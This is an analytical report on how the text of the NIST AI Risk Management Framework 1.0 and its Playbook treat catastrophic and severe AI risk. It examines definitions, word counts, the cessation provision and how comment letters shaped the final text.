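# Catastrophic and High-Consequence Risk in the Text of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0

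## What the framework is and how it defines risk

The AI Risk Management Framework is guidance for organizations that design, build, deploy or use artificial intelligence. It applies to any AI system in any sector, from hiring software to large language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first and so far only version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, on January 26, 2023. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science, testing guidance and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine anyone for ignoring the framework.

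Much of the text concerns familiar problems, such as systems that are unreliable, insecure, biased or hard to explain. In a few passages, NIST also mentions catastrophic risks, asks organizations to record how likely and how large each impact would be, and calls for development to stop when risk is unacceptable. How useful those passages are for managing extreme risks depends partly on the framework's definitions and on its structure, which NIST designed for AI risks of every size.

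### Origin and legal status

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The provision in the U.S. Code (2021) gave NIST's director two years from that date to work on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The director was to collaborate with other public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and to update the framework periodically. The statute therefore gave NIST no mandate to write binding rules.

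According to its development page (NIST, 2021, since updated), NIST issued a request for information in July 2021 and a concept paper that December. It then took comments on two drafts during 2022 and held workshops on them in March and October.

An organization can ignore the framework without breaking the law, unless another law or a contract incorporates it. For example, Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures pointing developers and deployers toward voluntary frameworks of this kind. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to use the framework.

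In mid-2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision. No revised text had appeared by early December 2026, so this report studies version 1.0.

NIST has begun to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", which can mislead readers. It made the change because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to do so, but the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*

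### Two parts and four functions

In Part 1 of the framework, NIST defines risk, discusses why AI risks are hard to measure and rank, and describes the intended readers. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Part 1 also contains the sentence about stopping development.

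Part 2 contains the Core, which divides the work of managing risk into four functions. Each function has categories with numbered subcategories, for a total of 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What an organization does under it | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Sets policies, roles and accountability for risk across the whole organization | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | Establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
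| MEASURE | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Decides whether to proceed, treats risks in order of priority, responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

The MAP 5 category covers a system's impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organizations and society. It has two subcategories. MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and MAP 5.2 covers regular contact with people outside the development team who may notice impacts the team has missed.

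NIST phrases nearly all the subcategories as results that an organization has already achieved. MAP 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." This wording does not specify who determines them. GOVERN 2.3 is one of the few subcategories that name a responsible party, making executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

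NIST writes that some organizations may select from among the categories and subcategories, while others may have the capacity to apply them all. Once a governance structure exists, an organization can take up the functions in whatever order it finds useful, though NIST expects most users to go from GOVERN to MAP and then to MEASURE or MANAGE. NIST says the specific actions beneath the subcategories are not "a checklist", and they need not follow a fixed sequence. NIST also sets no minimum selection, so a company can truthfully report that it uses the framework even if it has skipped MAP 5.1.

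Part 2 ends with a short description of profiles, documents that apply the functions and subcategories to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples and prescribes no template.

### The Playbook and its entry for MAP 5.1

The subcategories are brief, and most do not explain how to carry them out. NIST offers suggestions for doing so on a companion website, the Playbook, which has an entry for each subcategory. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and users may adopt whichever suggestions suit them. Each entry contains, in order, the text of the subcategory, an explanation headed "About", a list of suggested actions, a set of questions to answer in writing, and references.

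Subcategory MAP 5.1 calls for organizations to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they have found, whether beneficial or harmful. It lists evidence they might draw on: the system's expected use, how similar systems have performed, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders, "or other data".

According to NIST's *Map* pages, an organization can use these likelihood estimates to help decide whether to deploy a system. If it goes ahead, it can use likelihood and magnitude together to guide how much testing the system gets.

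There are four suggested actions:

- Set up scales for measuring impact and apply them uniformly to all the organization's AI systems. A scale may be as simple as red, amber and green, or may rest on simulations or econometric methods.
- Test the system at key stages of its life, in step with its impacts and with how often it changes.
- Record the likelihood and magnitude of benefits and harms for each characteristic of trustworthiness.
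- Establish red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, and trace the weaknesses they find to stages of the system's life and to possible effects downstream.

The written questions cover which populations the system affects, the organization's assessments of characteristics such as data security and privacy, and whether independent third parties can test the system. The references include a European Commission report on AI in medicine and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

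For MAP 5.1, NIST suggests some sources of evidence and advises organizations to build a scale. It leaves each organization to decide how many levels the scale has and what separates one level from the next.

### How NIST defines risk

NIST defines risk as "the composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be good, bad or both, so a risk in this sense may be an opportunity. For harm alone, NIST defines risk more narrowly, as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is.

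NIST credits other documents for both definitions of risk. It adapted the broader one from ISO 31000 (2018), the international standard on risk management. The narrower one comes from Circular A-130 (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on how federal agencies manage information. Both sources are general, and NIST applied to AI a definition that organizations already used for other risks.

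The narrower definition treats risk as a function of the probability of an event and the magnitude of the harm, but NIST does not specify the function. The simplest choice is to multiply the two, which gives the expected harm. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance of injuring one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring 100,000 people. Multiplication rates the two risks as equal, at 0.1 expected injuries each. An organization that thinks the second is worse needs a different function, which the definition also permits, such as one that gives extra weight to magnitude or one that treats harm above a certain size as unacceptable however unlikely it is.

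The framework's definition of risk sets no minimum probability and no maximum harm, so a rare disaster counts as a risk just as a frequent nuisance does. In the executive summary, NIST describes AI risks as high- or low-probability and high- or low-impact, and lists those who can be harmed, from individuals to society and the planet.

NIST warns in Part 1 that an organization's inability to measure a risk properly does not show that the risk is either high or low. MEASURE 1.1 accordingly covers documenting the risks that an organization will not or cannot measure.

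### The working terms, in a hospital

Four more terms do most of the work in the framework: risk tolerance, go/no-go, TEVV and residual risk. They are easiest to see in one ordinary case. Take a hospital that wants software to rank the patients in its emergency department by urgency. The department sees 50,000 people a year. (All the figures here are invented.)

Under MAP, the staff list what the software might do. It might get the sickest patients to a doctor sooner, but it might also rank a patient having a heart attack too low. Following MAP 5.1, they use a pilot to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of this harm. They estimate that the software will rank 1 patient in 1,000 dangerously low, or 50 a year, with consequences ranging from a longer wait to death.

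**Risk tolerance** is an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST does not prescribe it. The hospital should follow its sector's rules and guidelines if there are any, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance itself. For example, if its nurses make the same mistake with 20 patients a year without the software, the hospital might decide to accept no more than 20 a year with it. In the Playbook entry for MAP 1.5, NIST suggests setting a maximum like this and not deploying the system, or retiring it early, if the risk is higher.

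The **go/no-go decision** is the choice of whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all. After completing MAP, an organization should know enough to make this decision for the first time, and under MANAGE 1.1 it again determines whether development or deployment should proceed. The NIST Playbook says the decision can take account of stakeholders' views but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. It also says an organization may consider a "no-go" when mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. The hospital mapped its risks without much trouble, but it expects 50 errors and allows only 20, so its decision for now is "no-go".

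**TEVV** (test, evaluation, verification and validation) is the checking that produces figures like these. NIST recommends it throughout a system's life. For the hospital, it would mean asking early whether the patients in the software's training records resemble the hospital's own, validating the model during development, piloting it on the wards, and then tracking errors and recalibrating for as long as the software is in use. Ideally, the people who verify and validate are not the ones who test and evaluate.

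**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after an organization has treated it by reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Suppose the hospital has a nurse review every patient whom the software ranks as low priority, and estimates from a second pilot that 15 errors a year will remain. Those 15 errors are the residual risk. Under MEASURE 2.6, the residual negative risk of a system ready for deployment should not exceed the organization's risk tolerance. Since 15 is below the hospital's tolerance of 20, this risk no longer prevents deployment.

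NIST defines residual risk in two ways that do not quite agree. The Part 1 definition above comes from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk terms. MANAGE 1.4 instead defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The two definitions are close if "unmitigated" covers whatever part of a risk survives treatment. Taken literally, though, it covers only risks that nobody has reduced. The hospital has reduced the ranking error, so the sum would leave out the 15 patients and include only risks such as a computer outage that the hospital had decided to accept. The Part 1 definition is more usable because it produces a residual risk that can be compared with the tolerance under MEASURE 2.6.

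MANAGE 1.4 also calls for documenting residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, for only two groups, downstream acquirers of a system and its end users. In the hospital, the end user is the nurse who reads the ranking. The patient is what NIST calls an affected individual, a person who feels the effects of a system without necessarily interacting with it. MAP 5 covers such people, so the patient appears in the hospital's first list of impacts, but MANAGE 1.4 does not require the hospital to include the patient in its record of residual risk.

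## What the framework and its Playbook say about severe harm

The framework uses the word "catastrophic" once, in the sentence in section 1.2.3 about stopping development (the cessation provision). It uses "severe" twice and "severity" once. All four uses are in Part 1. None of the 72 subcategories of the Core, in Part 2, contains any of the three words.

Many other passages are broad enough to cover a disaster without mentioning one, so the reader has to infer that NIST meant to include very large harms.

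### Word counts

The Playbook has one page for each of the framework's four functions, *Govern*, *Map*, *Measure* and *Manage*. The table shows how often several words appear in the framework and on those pages. The framework counts cover the text, tables and captions, but not words inside figures. The Playbook counts include titles in the reference lists. The *Manage* counts stop partway through the references for MANAGE 2.2, the sixth of that page's 13 entries.

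| Word | Framework | GOVERN | MAP | MEASURE | MANAGE (to 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| severe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| severity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| societal | 10 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| extreme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| irreversible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| existential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Societal" is the only common word here, and it rarely refers to harm. Seven of its ten uses in the framework refer to things like societal values, norms and dynamics. The other three, in GOVERN 5.1, Appendix B and Appendix C, concern impacts on society. On the MAP page, five of the seven uses are in the phrase "societal values".

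"Extreme" appears once, under MEASURE 2.6, where NIST suggests testing systems in "extreme conditions", so it describes the test rather than the harm. The Playbook's four uses of "severity" are also fairly routine. Three are about rating impacts or risks, and one is about software bugs.

These counts are for version 1.0, which NIST is revising. According to a later note on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Severe harm is not among those subjects.

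### Where NIST names severe harm

Section 1.2.3 covers which risks to treat first. NIST first cautions that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and resources are scarce. It then says that the risks an organization determines to be highest "call for the most urgent prioritization and most thorough risk management process".

The cessation provision comes next. It applies where an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels". NIST gives three examples:

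- "significant negative impacts are imminent"
- "severe harms are actually occurring"
- "catastrophic risks are present"

In such cases, NIST says, both development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization's risks can be "sufficiently managed". What each of these phrases requires, and of whom, needs separate treatment.

The same sentence appears in NIST's web version, *Framing Risk* (2023), where the section is numbered 1.1.3 instead of 1.2.3.

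Later in the section, NIST says systems may deserve a higher initial priority if they learn from sensitive data, such as personal information, or if their outputs affect people directly or indirectly. Systems may deserve a lower one if they interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment.

A system that balances a power grid could fit both descriptions. It might interact only with other machines and be trained only on sensor readings, yet its failure could leave a city without electricity. NIST adds that systems which do not face people can have "downstream safety or social implications", so an organization could still give the grid system a higher priority. But the initial sorting depends on the kind of data and the contact with people, not on how bad the worst outcome would be.

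Section 3.2 covers safety, one of the seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment when used under defined conditions. The definition comes from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022).

NIST says that safety risks with a potential for serious injury or death call for the most urgent priority and the most thorough risk management process. Section 1.2.3 uses the same wording for the risks that an organization determines are its highest, but here NIST itself gives these risks the highest priority.

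However, the threshold for this top priority is low. It would cover a hypothetical delivery robot that could break a pedestrian's leg as well as a hypothetical system that could help someone start a pandemic. NIST says the right approach may depend on the severity of the risk, but it describes no higher priority for harm to thousands or millions of people.

In Section 3.2, NIST also recommends considering safety as early as possible, in planning and design. Other approaches include rigorous simulation, testing in the setting where the system will work, and real-time monitoring. People should also be able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its "intended or expected functionality". Engineers build this capability into the system, whereas the cessation provision is about an organization halting its own work, which it could do even if the system were behaving as designed.

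NIST points to transportation and healthcare as models of good practice. It also says that explaining and documenting risks "based on empirical evidence of incidents" makes operation safer. There is no such evidence for a disaster that has never happened, which is one reason to doubt that ordinary risk ratings can handle one.

The framework's other use of "severe" is in Section 3.4, on accountability and transparency. NIST says there that developers and deployers should consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion when consequences are severe, "such as when life and liberty are at stake". The example suggests that a consequence can be severe even if it falls on one person, such as a defendant kept in jail because a court relied on faulty software.

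This instruction is also much weaker than the cessation provision. NIST asks organizations to "consider" changing their transparency and accountability practices, and does not mention withdrawing systems here.

### Where severe harm is only implied

NIST describes AI risks most broadly in the executive summary, where it says they can be high- or low-probability, high- or low-impact, systemic or localized, and short- or long-term. This range includes a rare disaster that affects a whole society. But NIST does not single out that combination or say whether low-probability, high-impact risks need different treatment from others.

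Figure 1, in section 1.1, gives examples of potential harms to people, organizations and ecosystems. These harms extend well beyond a system's users and the company that runs it. NIST introduces the figure by warning that the degree of harm can be hard to assess.

Two remarks in section 1.2 bear on extreme risks without mentioning them. In section 1.2.1, NIST says that some risks may be latent at first and may grow as a system adapts and evolves. A low rating early in development may therefore not last. In section 1.2.2, NIST says that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. NIST does not name these cases, but one could infer that catastrophic risk is among them, since there is no agreed tolerance for it.

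Section 3.3 covers security, including the theft of models and their "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)". The most serious attacks using AI would fall under this heading, but NIST discusses them only as a type of security problem and does not discuss how much damage an attacker could do.

In Part 2, several categories and subcategories would apply to severe harm if an organization chose to read them that way:

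| Item | What it covers | Bearing on severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | Understanding and documenting possible impacts on individuals, communities, organizations, society and the planet | Brings harm on a planetary scale within scope |
| MAP 5 (heading) | Characterizing impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organizations and society | Includes harm to a whole society, but omits the environment and the planet |
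| MEASURE 2.6 | Showing that a system is safe and can fail safely, particularly beyond its knowledge limits | Extends to failures outside the conditions that developers expected |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Considering ways to track risks that current techniques cannot easily assess | Could include disasters that have never happened |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk | Covers surprises, but presupposes that recovery is possible |
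| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and responsibilities for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system | Applies when performance or outcomes are inconsistent with intended use, whatever the size of the harm |

MAP 5's omission of the planet may be a drafting accident, since NIST includes the planet in MAP 1.1 and in its general account of harm. It still matters to anyone who follows the text closely, because MAP 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, comes under the MAP 5 heading. MEASURE 2.12 concerns the environment, but it covers the effects of training and managing models, such as energy use, not accidents caused by deployed systems.

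### Appendix B and unpredictable models

Appendix B compares AI with traditional software. NIST writes there that, "As with traditional software", risks from AI can be "bigger than an enterprise, span organizations, and lead to societal impacts". NIST thus presents the scale of the harm as something the two technologies have in common, although the sentence looks like a statement about the special dangers of AI if its opening words are left out.

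What NIST does regard as new or increased is a list of 14 problems. Many are about data, privacy or maintenance, but a few make severe harm harder to foresee:

- Changes during training, whether or not anyone intended them, may fundamentally alter how a system performs.
- It is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail when they have emergent properties. A pre-trained model is one that developers have already trained on a large body of data and that others can adapt. Emergent properties are abilities or behaviors that nobody specifically planned.
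- Developers may be unable to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures".
- It is difficult to test AI systems regularly, or even to determine what to test.

NIST adds that guidance available before the framework could not "confront the challenging risks related to generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

All of this concerns unpredictability rather than severity. A model can fail in a way nobody foresaw and do no harm beyond a wrong answer. To get from Appendix B to catastrophic risk, a reader has to combine NIST's separate statements that the effects of AI can extend to society and that people cannot reliably predict how large models will fail. That inference is reasonable, but NIST does not make it.

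### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook is more concrete than the framework in a few places. It comes closest to describing catastrophe under GOVERN 1.3, which concerns how much risk management a system needs. NIST describes a range "from negligible to critical", where negligible means almost no risk and critical means risks that can result in "irredeemable human, reputational, financial, or environmental losses".

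"Irredeemable" is close in meaning to "irreversible", a word that NIST does not use. The top of this range would cover events of very different sizes, from disasters that affect the public to a small company permanently losing its reputation. NIST uses the same phrase, "from negligible to critical", under MAP 1.5 without explaining either end.

Under GOVERN 5.2, NIST also suggests policies for retiring systems early when they "surpass an organization's ability to reasonably mitigate risks". This is one of several Playbook suggestions that could support a decision to stop.

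The MAP page gives more detail on how a large harm might come about. Under MAP 2.2, NIST suggests documenting a system's connections to external networks, financial markets and critical infrastructure that could create negative externalities, which are harms to outsiders, and considering these when deciding whether to deploy the system and when to retire it. This is probably the Playbook's most useful advice for finding risks that could spread, because an organization can check a specific feature of the system, such as whether it can place trades or control a water plant, even with no idea how likely a disaster is.

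Under MAP 2.3, NIST suggests checking for capabilities beyond those planned, and revisiting earlier risk management when new ones appear. For example, a company that built a model to help programmers might discover that it could also write effective malicious software. Under MAP 3.3, NIST says that large language models and open-ended chatbots on the internet have many risks that may be difficult to map, measure and manage, and gives a chatbot with template replies as an easier case. Under MAP 5.2, it adds national security to the list of things that AI can harm.

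Elsewhere on the page, the range of harm is narrower. Under MAP 3.2, NIST says negative impacts may run from minor annoyance to serious injury, financial losses or action by regulators, but it does not mention deaths. It suggests asking who and what could be harmed, and when and how harm could arise. None of these questions is about how many people would be harmed, although magnitude comes up later, under MAP 5.1.

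On the MEASURE page, under MEASURE 1.3, NIST says that risk management can become more reliable if measurements go beyond averages across test cases, or focus on pockets of failure with potentially significant costs. This matters for rare harms. If a system passes 9,990 of 10,000 tests, the ten failures could all be in situations where a mistake kills someone, and an organization that looked only at the average would miss this.

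The Playbook's most vivid examples of physical disaster are under MEASURE 2.12, the subcategory on environmental impact. NIST suggests there that organizations record whether their deployed systems could cause pollution, toxic spills, fires or explosions. These examples partly make up for the subcategory's narrow wording. Under MEASURE 2.6, the Playbook suggests testing systems under conditions like those of past incidents and near-misses, as well as beyond their known limitations. Under MEASURE 3.2, it suggests determining how often hard-to-measure risks occur and how severe they are, and using the results in go/no-go decisions about later versions.

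For MANAGE 1.3, NIST suggests giving priority to risks that involve physical safety, legal liabilities, regulatory compliance, or negative impacts on individuals, groups or society. It does not rank these risks, so a threat to many lives appears in the same list as a threat of litigation. For MANAGE 2.1, NIST suggests identifying how to allocate resources for several kinds of system, including those with high uncertainty and those with insufficient risk management.

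*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sorts the suggested actions for the MANAGE function into seven main recommendations. The last is to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerance. As elsewhere in the framework, the organization chooses its own tolerance, so a very permissive organization might never have to act on this recommendation.

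### The reference to a paper on catastrophic risk

All three uses of "catastrophic" in the Playbook are in the title of one paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), whose subtitle includes the words "AI Catastrophic Risks". Its authors are Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke.

NIST lists this paper among the references for MAP 5.1, the subcategory on likelihood and magnitude. It also lists the paper under GOVERN 4.2, on documenting and communicating risks, and MANAGE 2.2, on sustaining the value of deployed systems. The paper fits naturally under the first two. Its connection to MANAGE 2.2 is less obvious, though NIST groups it there with resources on safety, validity and reliability.

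These references show that people at NIST knew of work on catastrophic AI risk and thought it relevant to rating impacts, but not that NIST endorsed the paper's methods. None of the three entries describes the paper or mentions it in the explanation or suggested actions. Even the Playbook's suggestions are optional, and an item in a reading list is weaker than a suggestion.

### What is absent

Neither the framework nor the Playbook passages covered here contain the following:

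- **A definition of catastrophe.** NIST defines risk, residual risk and safety, but not "catastrophic", "severe" or "significant". An organization has to decide for itself what these words mean before it can apply the cessation provision.
- **An impact scale.** NIST leaves this to each organization, and gives no number of deaths, sum of money or area of damage that would separate one level from the next.
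- **A probability floor.** NIST does not say how unlikely a disaster must be before an organization may disregard it. It also gives no probability above which a possible disaster becomes unacceptable.
- **Named extreme scenarios.** The text of the framework does not mention engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons, attacks on power grids or AI systems that escape human control. The Playbook's spills, fires and explosions are the nearest equivalents, and most such accidents would be local.
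- **A separate category for irreversible harm.** Apart from the "irredeemable" losses under GOVERN 1.3, NIST does not distinguish harm that people can repair from harm that they cannot.

Some of these gaps follow from NIST's aims for the framework. In Appendix D, NIST says the framework should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and apply to any AI technology. A fixed scale or probability floor would have been hard to reconcile with those aims, since a hospital and a video game maker face such different risks. The lack of a definition is harder to explain. NIST says in the same appendix that the framework should also offer "taxonomy, terminology, definitions, metrics, and characterizations for AI risk", and it could have defined "catastrophic" without telling anyone how much risk to accept.

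## The view that the text already covers extreme risks

On one view, NIST's general wording already covers extreme risks, even though the framework neither defines catastrophe nor gives a scale for it. An organization that applies that wording honestly would therefore deal with the worst outcomes along with the ordinary ones.

### The argument from broad definitions

The argument starts from NIST's definition of risk, which sets no upper limit on harm, and its list of who or what can be harmed, which includes society and the planet. A pandemic that someone started with the help of an AI system would have some probability and would cause very large harm to society, so it meets the definition. A company could exclude it only by adding a limit that NIST did not write.

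The subcategories also give such a risk somewhere to go. Suppose a company is building a large language model, and one of its biologists worries that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. If the company applied the framework in full, it would:

- document the possible harm to society (MAP 1.1) and its likelihood and magnitude (MAP 5.1)
- choose ways to measure the risks it has listed, starting with the most significant, and record any that it cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1)
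- show before deployment that the remaining risk is within its tolerance (MEASURE 2.6)
- decide whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1)

If the company concluded that a catastrophic risk was present, the cessation provision would tell it to stop until it could manage the risk.

None of these steps requires a separate chapter on catastrophe, and there is a case for leaving it out. NIST says it designed the framework to address new risks as they emerge, and that this flexibility matters most "where impacts are not easily foreseeable". A list of disasters written in January 2023 might have omitted the ones that worry people most a few years later. NIST also advises organizations to manage AI risks alongside other critical risks, such as cybersecurity.

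As an argument about scope, this is convincing. The framework does cover extreme risks in the sense that nothing in it excludes them.

### The Berkeley letter

In June 2022, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues warned in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that some AI systems could have catastrophic consequences for whole societies. That August, NIST published the second draft of its framework, in which it already said that development should cease where catastrophic risks are present. On September 28, Barrett, Hendrycks, their two co-authors and Mark Nitzberg, all affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, sent NIST their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, the group's fourth submission on the framework.

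The researchers urged NIST to keep the sentence about catastrophic risks. They argued that people broadly agree on giving priority to the highest risks, including catastrophic ones, while accepting that the details of risk tolerance would depend on context, including regulation. They also cited a precedent: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers readers, through a catalog of security controls, to the agency's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, which has a scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organizations or society.

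NIST kept the sentence but changed some of its wording. SP 800-30 shows that rating catastrophic effects was not new for NIST. It is weaker evidence about disasters on the scale of a pandemic, because a major financial loss can count as a "severe or catastrophic" effect in that document.

Schuett and Anderljung (2022), then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had cited the same precedent five months earlier in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. They thought the draft put too little emphasis on catastrophic risk. NIST's concept paper of December 2021 had recommended managing the combined risk from unlikely, high-consequence effects of AI and ensuring the "alignment" of increasingly powerful systems, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. The initial draft left this passage out, and Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to restore it.

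The second draft mentioned catastrophic risk again, but only in the sentence about stopping. Neither of the concept paper's two recommendations is in version 1.0. This counts against the view that the text already covers extreme risks, because NIST removed wording aimed directly at rare disasters and did not restore it. A defender of the view could reply that NIST thought the general wording made the specific wording unnecessary.

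### What happened to the proposed edits

The UC Berkeley researchers also proposed many smaller changes. The table compares those most relevant to severe harm with the text before and after.

| Subject | NIST's second draft | UC Berkeley's proposal | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent risks | Organizations "will want to identify and track" them | Risk management "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking" them | Same as the proposal |
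| Hostile use | "unexpected or adversarial use" | Add "(or abuse/misuse)" | Adds "(or abuse or misuse)" |
| Showing safety | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed" | "The AI system to be deployed" |
| Uses to document (MAP 1.1) | "Intended purpose" | Add other beneficial uses, and possibly misuse | Adds "potentially beneficial uses" but not misuse |
| Risks to measure (MEASURE 1.1) | "the most significant risks" | "identified risks" | Risks listed under MAP, "starting with the most significant" |
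| Risks to respond to (MANAGE 1.3) | "the most significant risks" | "identified risks" | Risks "deemed high priority" |

The first three edits match or nearly match, but they differ in importance. The only reason the researchers gave for rewording the sentence on emergent risks was that the original might not be accurate. The new sentence describes tracking these risks as helpful but is still not an instruction to track them.

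The edit on safety matters more. The draft wording could have suggested that a company could wait until after release to test a product, and version 1.0 removes that reading. NIST also added a condition the letter had not requested, that the system's residual negative risk must not exceed the organization's risk tolerance.

NIST adopted only part of the proposal on misuse. The discussion of security in Part 1 includes the phrase "abuse or misuse". The researchers also wanted organizations to identify cases of misuse under MAP 5.1, and possibly under MAP 1.1 and MEASURE 2.7, but none of these subcategories mentions it. Instead, NIST added a line to the introduction to MAP about anticipating the risks of using systems "beyond intended use". An organization could still include misuse among the negative impacts in MAP 1.1, but the subcategory does not prompt it to.

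The researchers objected to the phrase "most significant risks" because organizations might ignore other risks. NIST compromised on measurement but kept a narrower scope for responses. As a result, if a company decides that a disaster is too unlikely to be a high priority, MANAGE 1.3 does not call for a plan to deal with it.

The letter's most detailed proposals were for the Playbook. The researchers wrote that the entry on identifying impacts "could provide much more direct guidance". They offered text from their paper on what could lead to catastrophe, such as AI systems failing together across critical infrastructure, or engineers giving a system badly chosen goals. As a smaller step, they suggested that NIST list the paper as a reference. The published entry for MAP 5.1 lists the paper, but its suggested actions include none of the proposed text.

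NIST also appears not to have adopted a two-word correction. The draft Playbook's explanation of how to use impact estimates mentioned only likelihood, but the researchers thought NIST must have meant "likelihood and magnitude". They warned that considering likelihood alone could lead organizations to overlook rare events with serious consequences. The published Playbook still mentions only likelihood in connection with the decision to deploy. An organization that followed this literally could approve a system because a disaster was unlikely, without considering how bad it would be.

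Overall, NIST accepted several corrections to its wording but not the additions that would have told organizations what a catastrophic risk might look like.

### What the matches prove

A match between the letter and version 1.0 does not prove that the letter caused the change. The evidence that it did is strongest for emergent risks, where the two texts share 13 consecutive words. But NIST uses the same opening, "Organizations' risk management efforts will be enhanced by", in its section on fairness, for which the letter proposed nothing similar. NIST may have taken the phrase from the letter and reused it, or it may have written the phrase itself.

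The other two matches are weaker evidence. Many careful readers could have noticed that the draft referred to a "deployed product" when it should have covered testing before deployment. Schuett and Anderljung had raised misuse in April, giving the example of a drug discovery system that someone could use to identify new toxins. They wanted "Misuse/Abuse" to be a separate characteristic in the framework's list of risks, but NIST did not add it.

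Other commenters' wording also appears in the final text. Amazon Web Services proposed saying that AI systems can worsen inequitable outcomes "without proper controls", and that a developer can have "a different risk perspective" from a company that deploys its model. Version 1.0 uses both phrases in sentences very close to Amazon's. Amazon objected to the "alarmist tone" of a passage on bias and was not pressing for more attention to catastrophe.

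It therefore seems likely that NIST drew on comments from groups with quite different aims. The Berkeley letter probably had some influence, but finding its wording in the framework does not show that NIST shared the letter's concern with extreme risks.

### EPIC's reading of MAP

Further support for the view comes from a group with other priorities. EPIC, the privacy advocacy group, published an article by Grant Fergusson on the MAP function on April 6, 2023, as part of a series meant to turn the framework into "more actionable instructions". It condenses the suggested actions into five recommendations:

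- Keep up with standards and engage with a wide range of stakeholders.
- Document every step of development.
- Design the system with its social and human context in mind.
- Resolve conflicts between the system's goals, risks and impacts, and use something other than AI if that would be more trustworthy.
- Set testing procedures, risk tolerance levels or other criteria to guide oversight and deployment.

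EPIC also says, based on the Playbook's entry for MAP 1.5, that organizations should stop deploying a system, or decommission it, when it exceeds their maximum risk tolerance. It lists regularly evaluating the costs of failures to inform the decision whether to deploy (MAP 3.2), treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk (MAP 4.2), and having a team independent of the developers assess impacts and their likelihood (MAP 5.2).

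A company could apply all of these actions, as written, to a catastrophic risk. EPIC's article is therefore good evidence that a reader can get a definite procedure from MAP, including a rule for stopping.

However, EPIC's concern was not extreme risk. The group works on privacy, open government and democratic values, and the article does not mention catastrophe. The examples in the actions it quotes include job candidates who miss out on interviews and systems that try to infer a person's "hireability" or "criminality".

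EPIC's reading is also stricter than the framework. The maximum tolerance is only a suggestion in the Playbook, so a company could satisfy MAP 1.5 without naming a level of risk at which it would stop.

### From permission to action

The evidence so far shows that an organization can use the framework for extreme risks, but not that the framework will lead one to do so. In section 1.2.4, NIST says that effective risk management requires accountability, clear roles, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that "Use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

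The difficulty is that the first company's worried biologist had already noticed the danger, so the company had something to put through the framework's steps. Suppose a second company builds a similar model, and nobody there thinks of viruses. Its staff list wrong answers, biased outputs and leaks of personal data, rate each one, reduce the worst and release the model.

The second company has also followed MAP 5.1, which applies to "each identified impact". The subcategory lists evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. If no AI system has ever contributed to a pandemic, that evidence may give the staff no reason to consider one.

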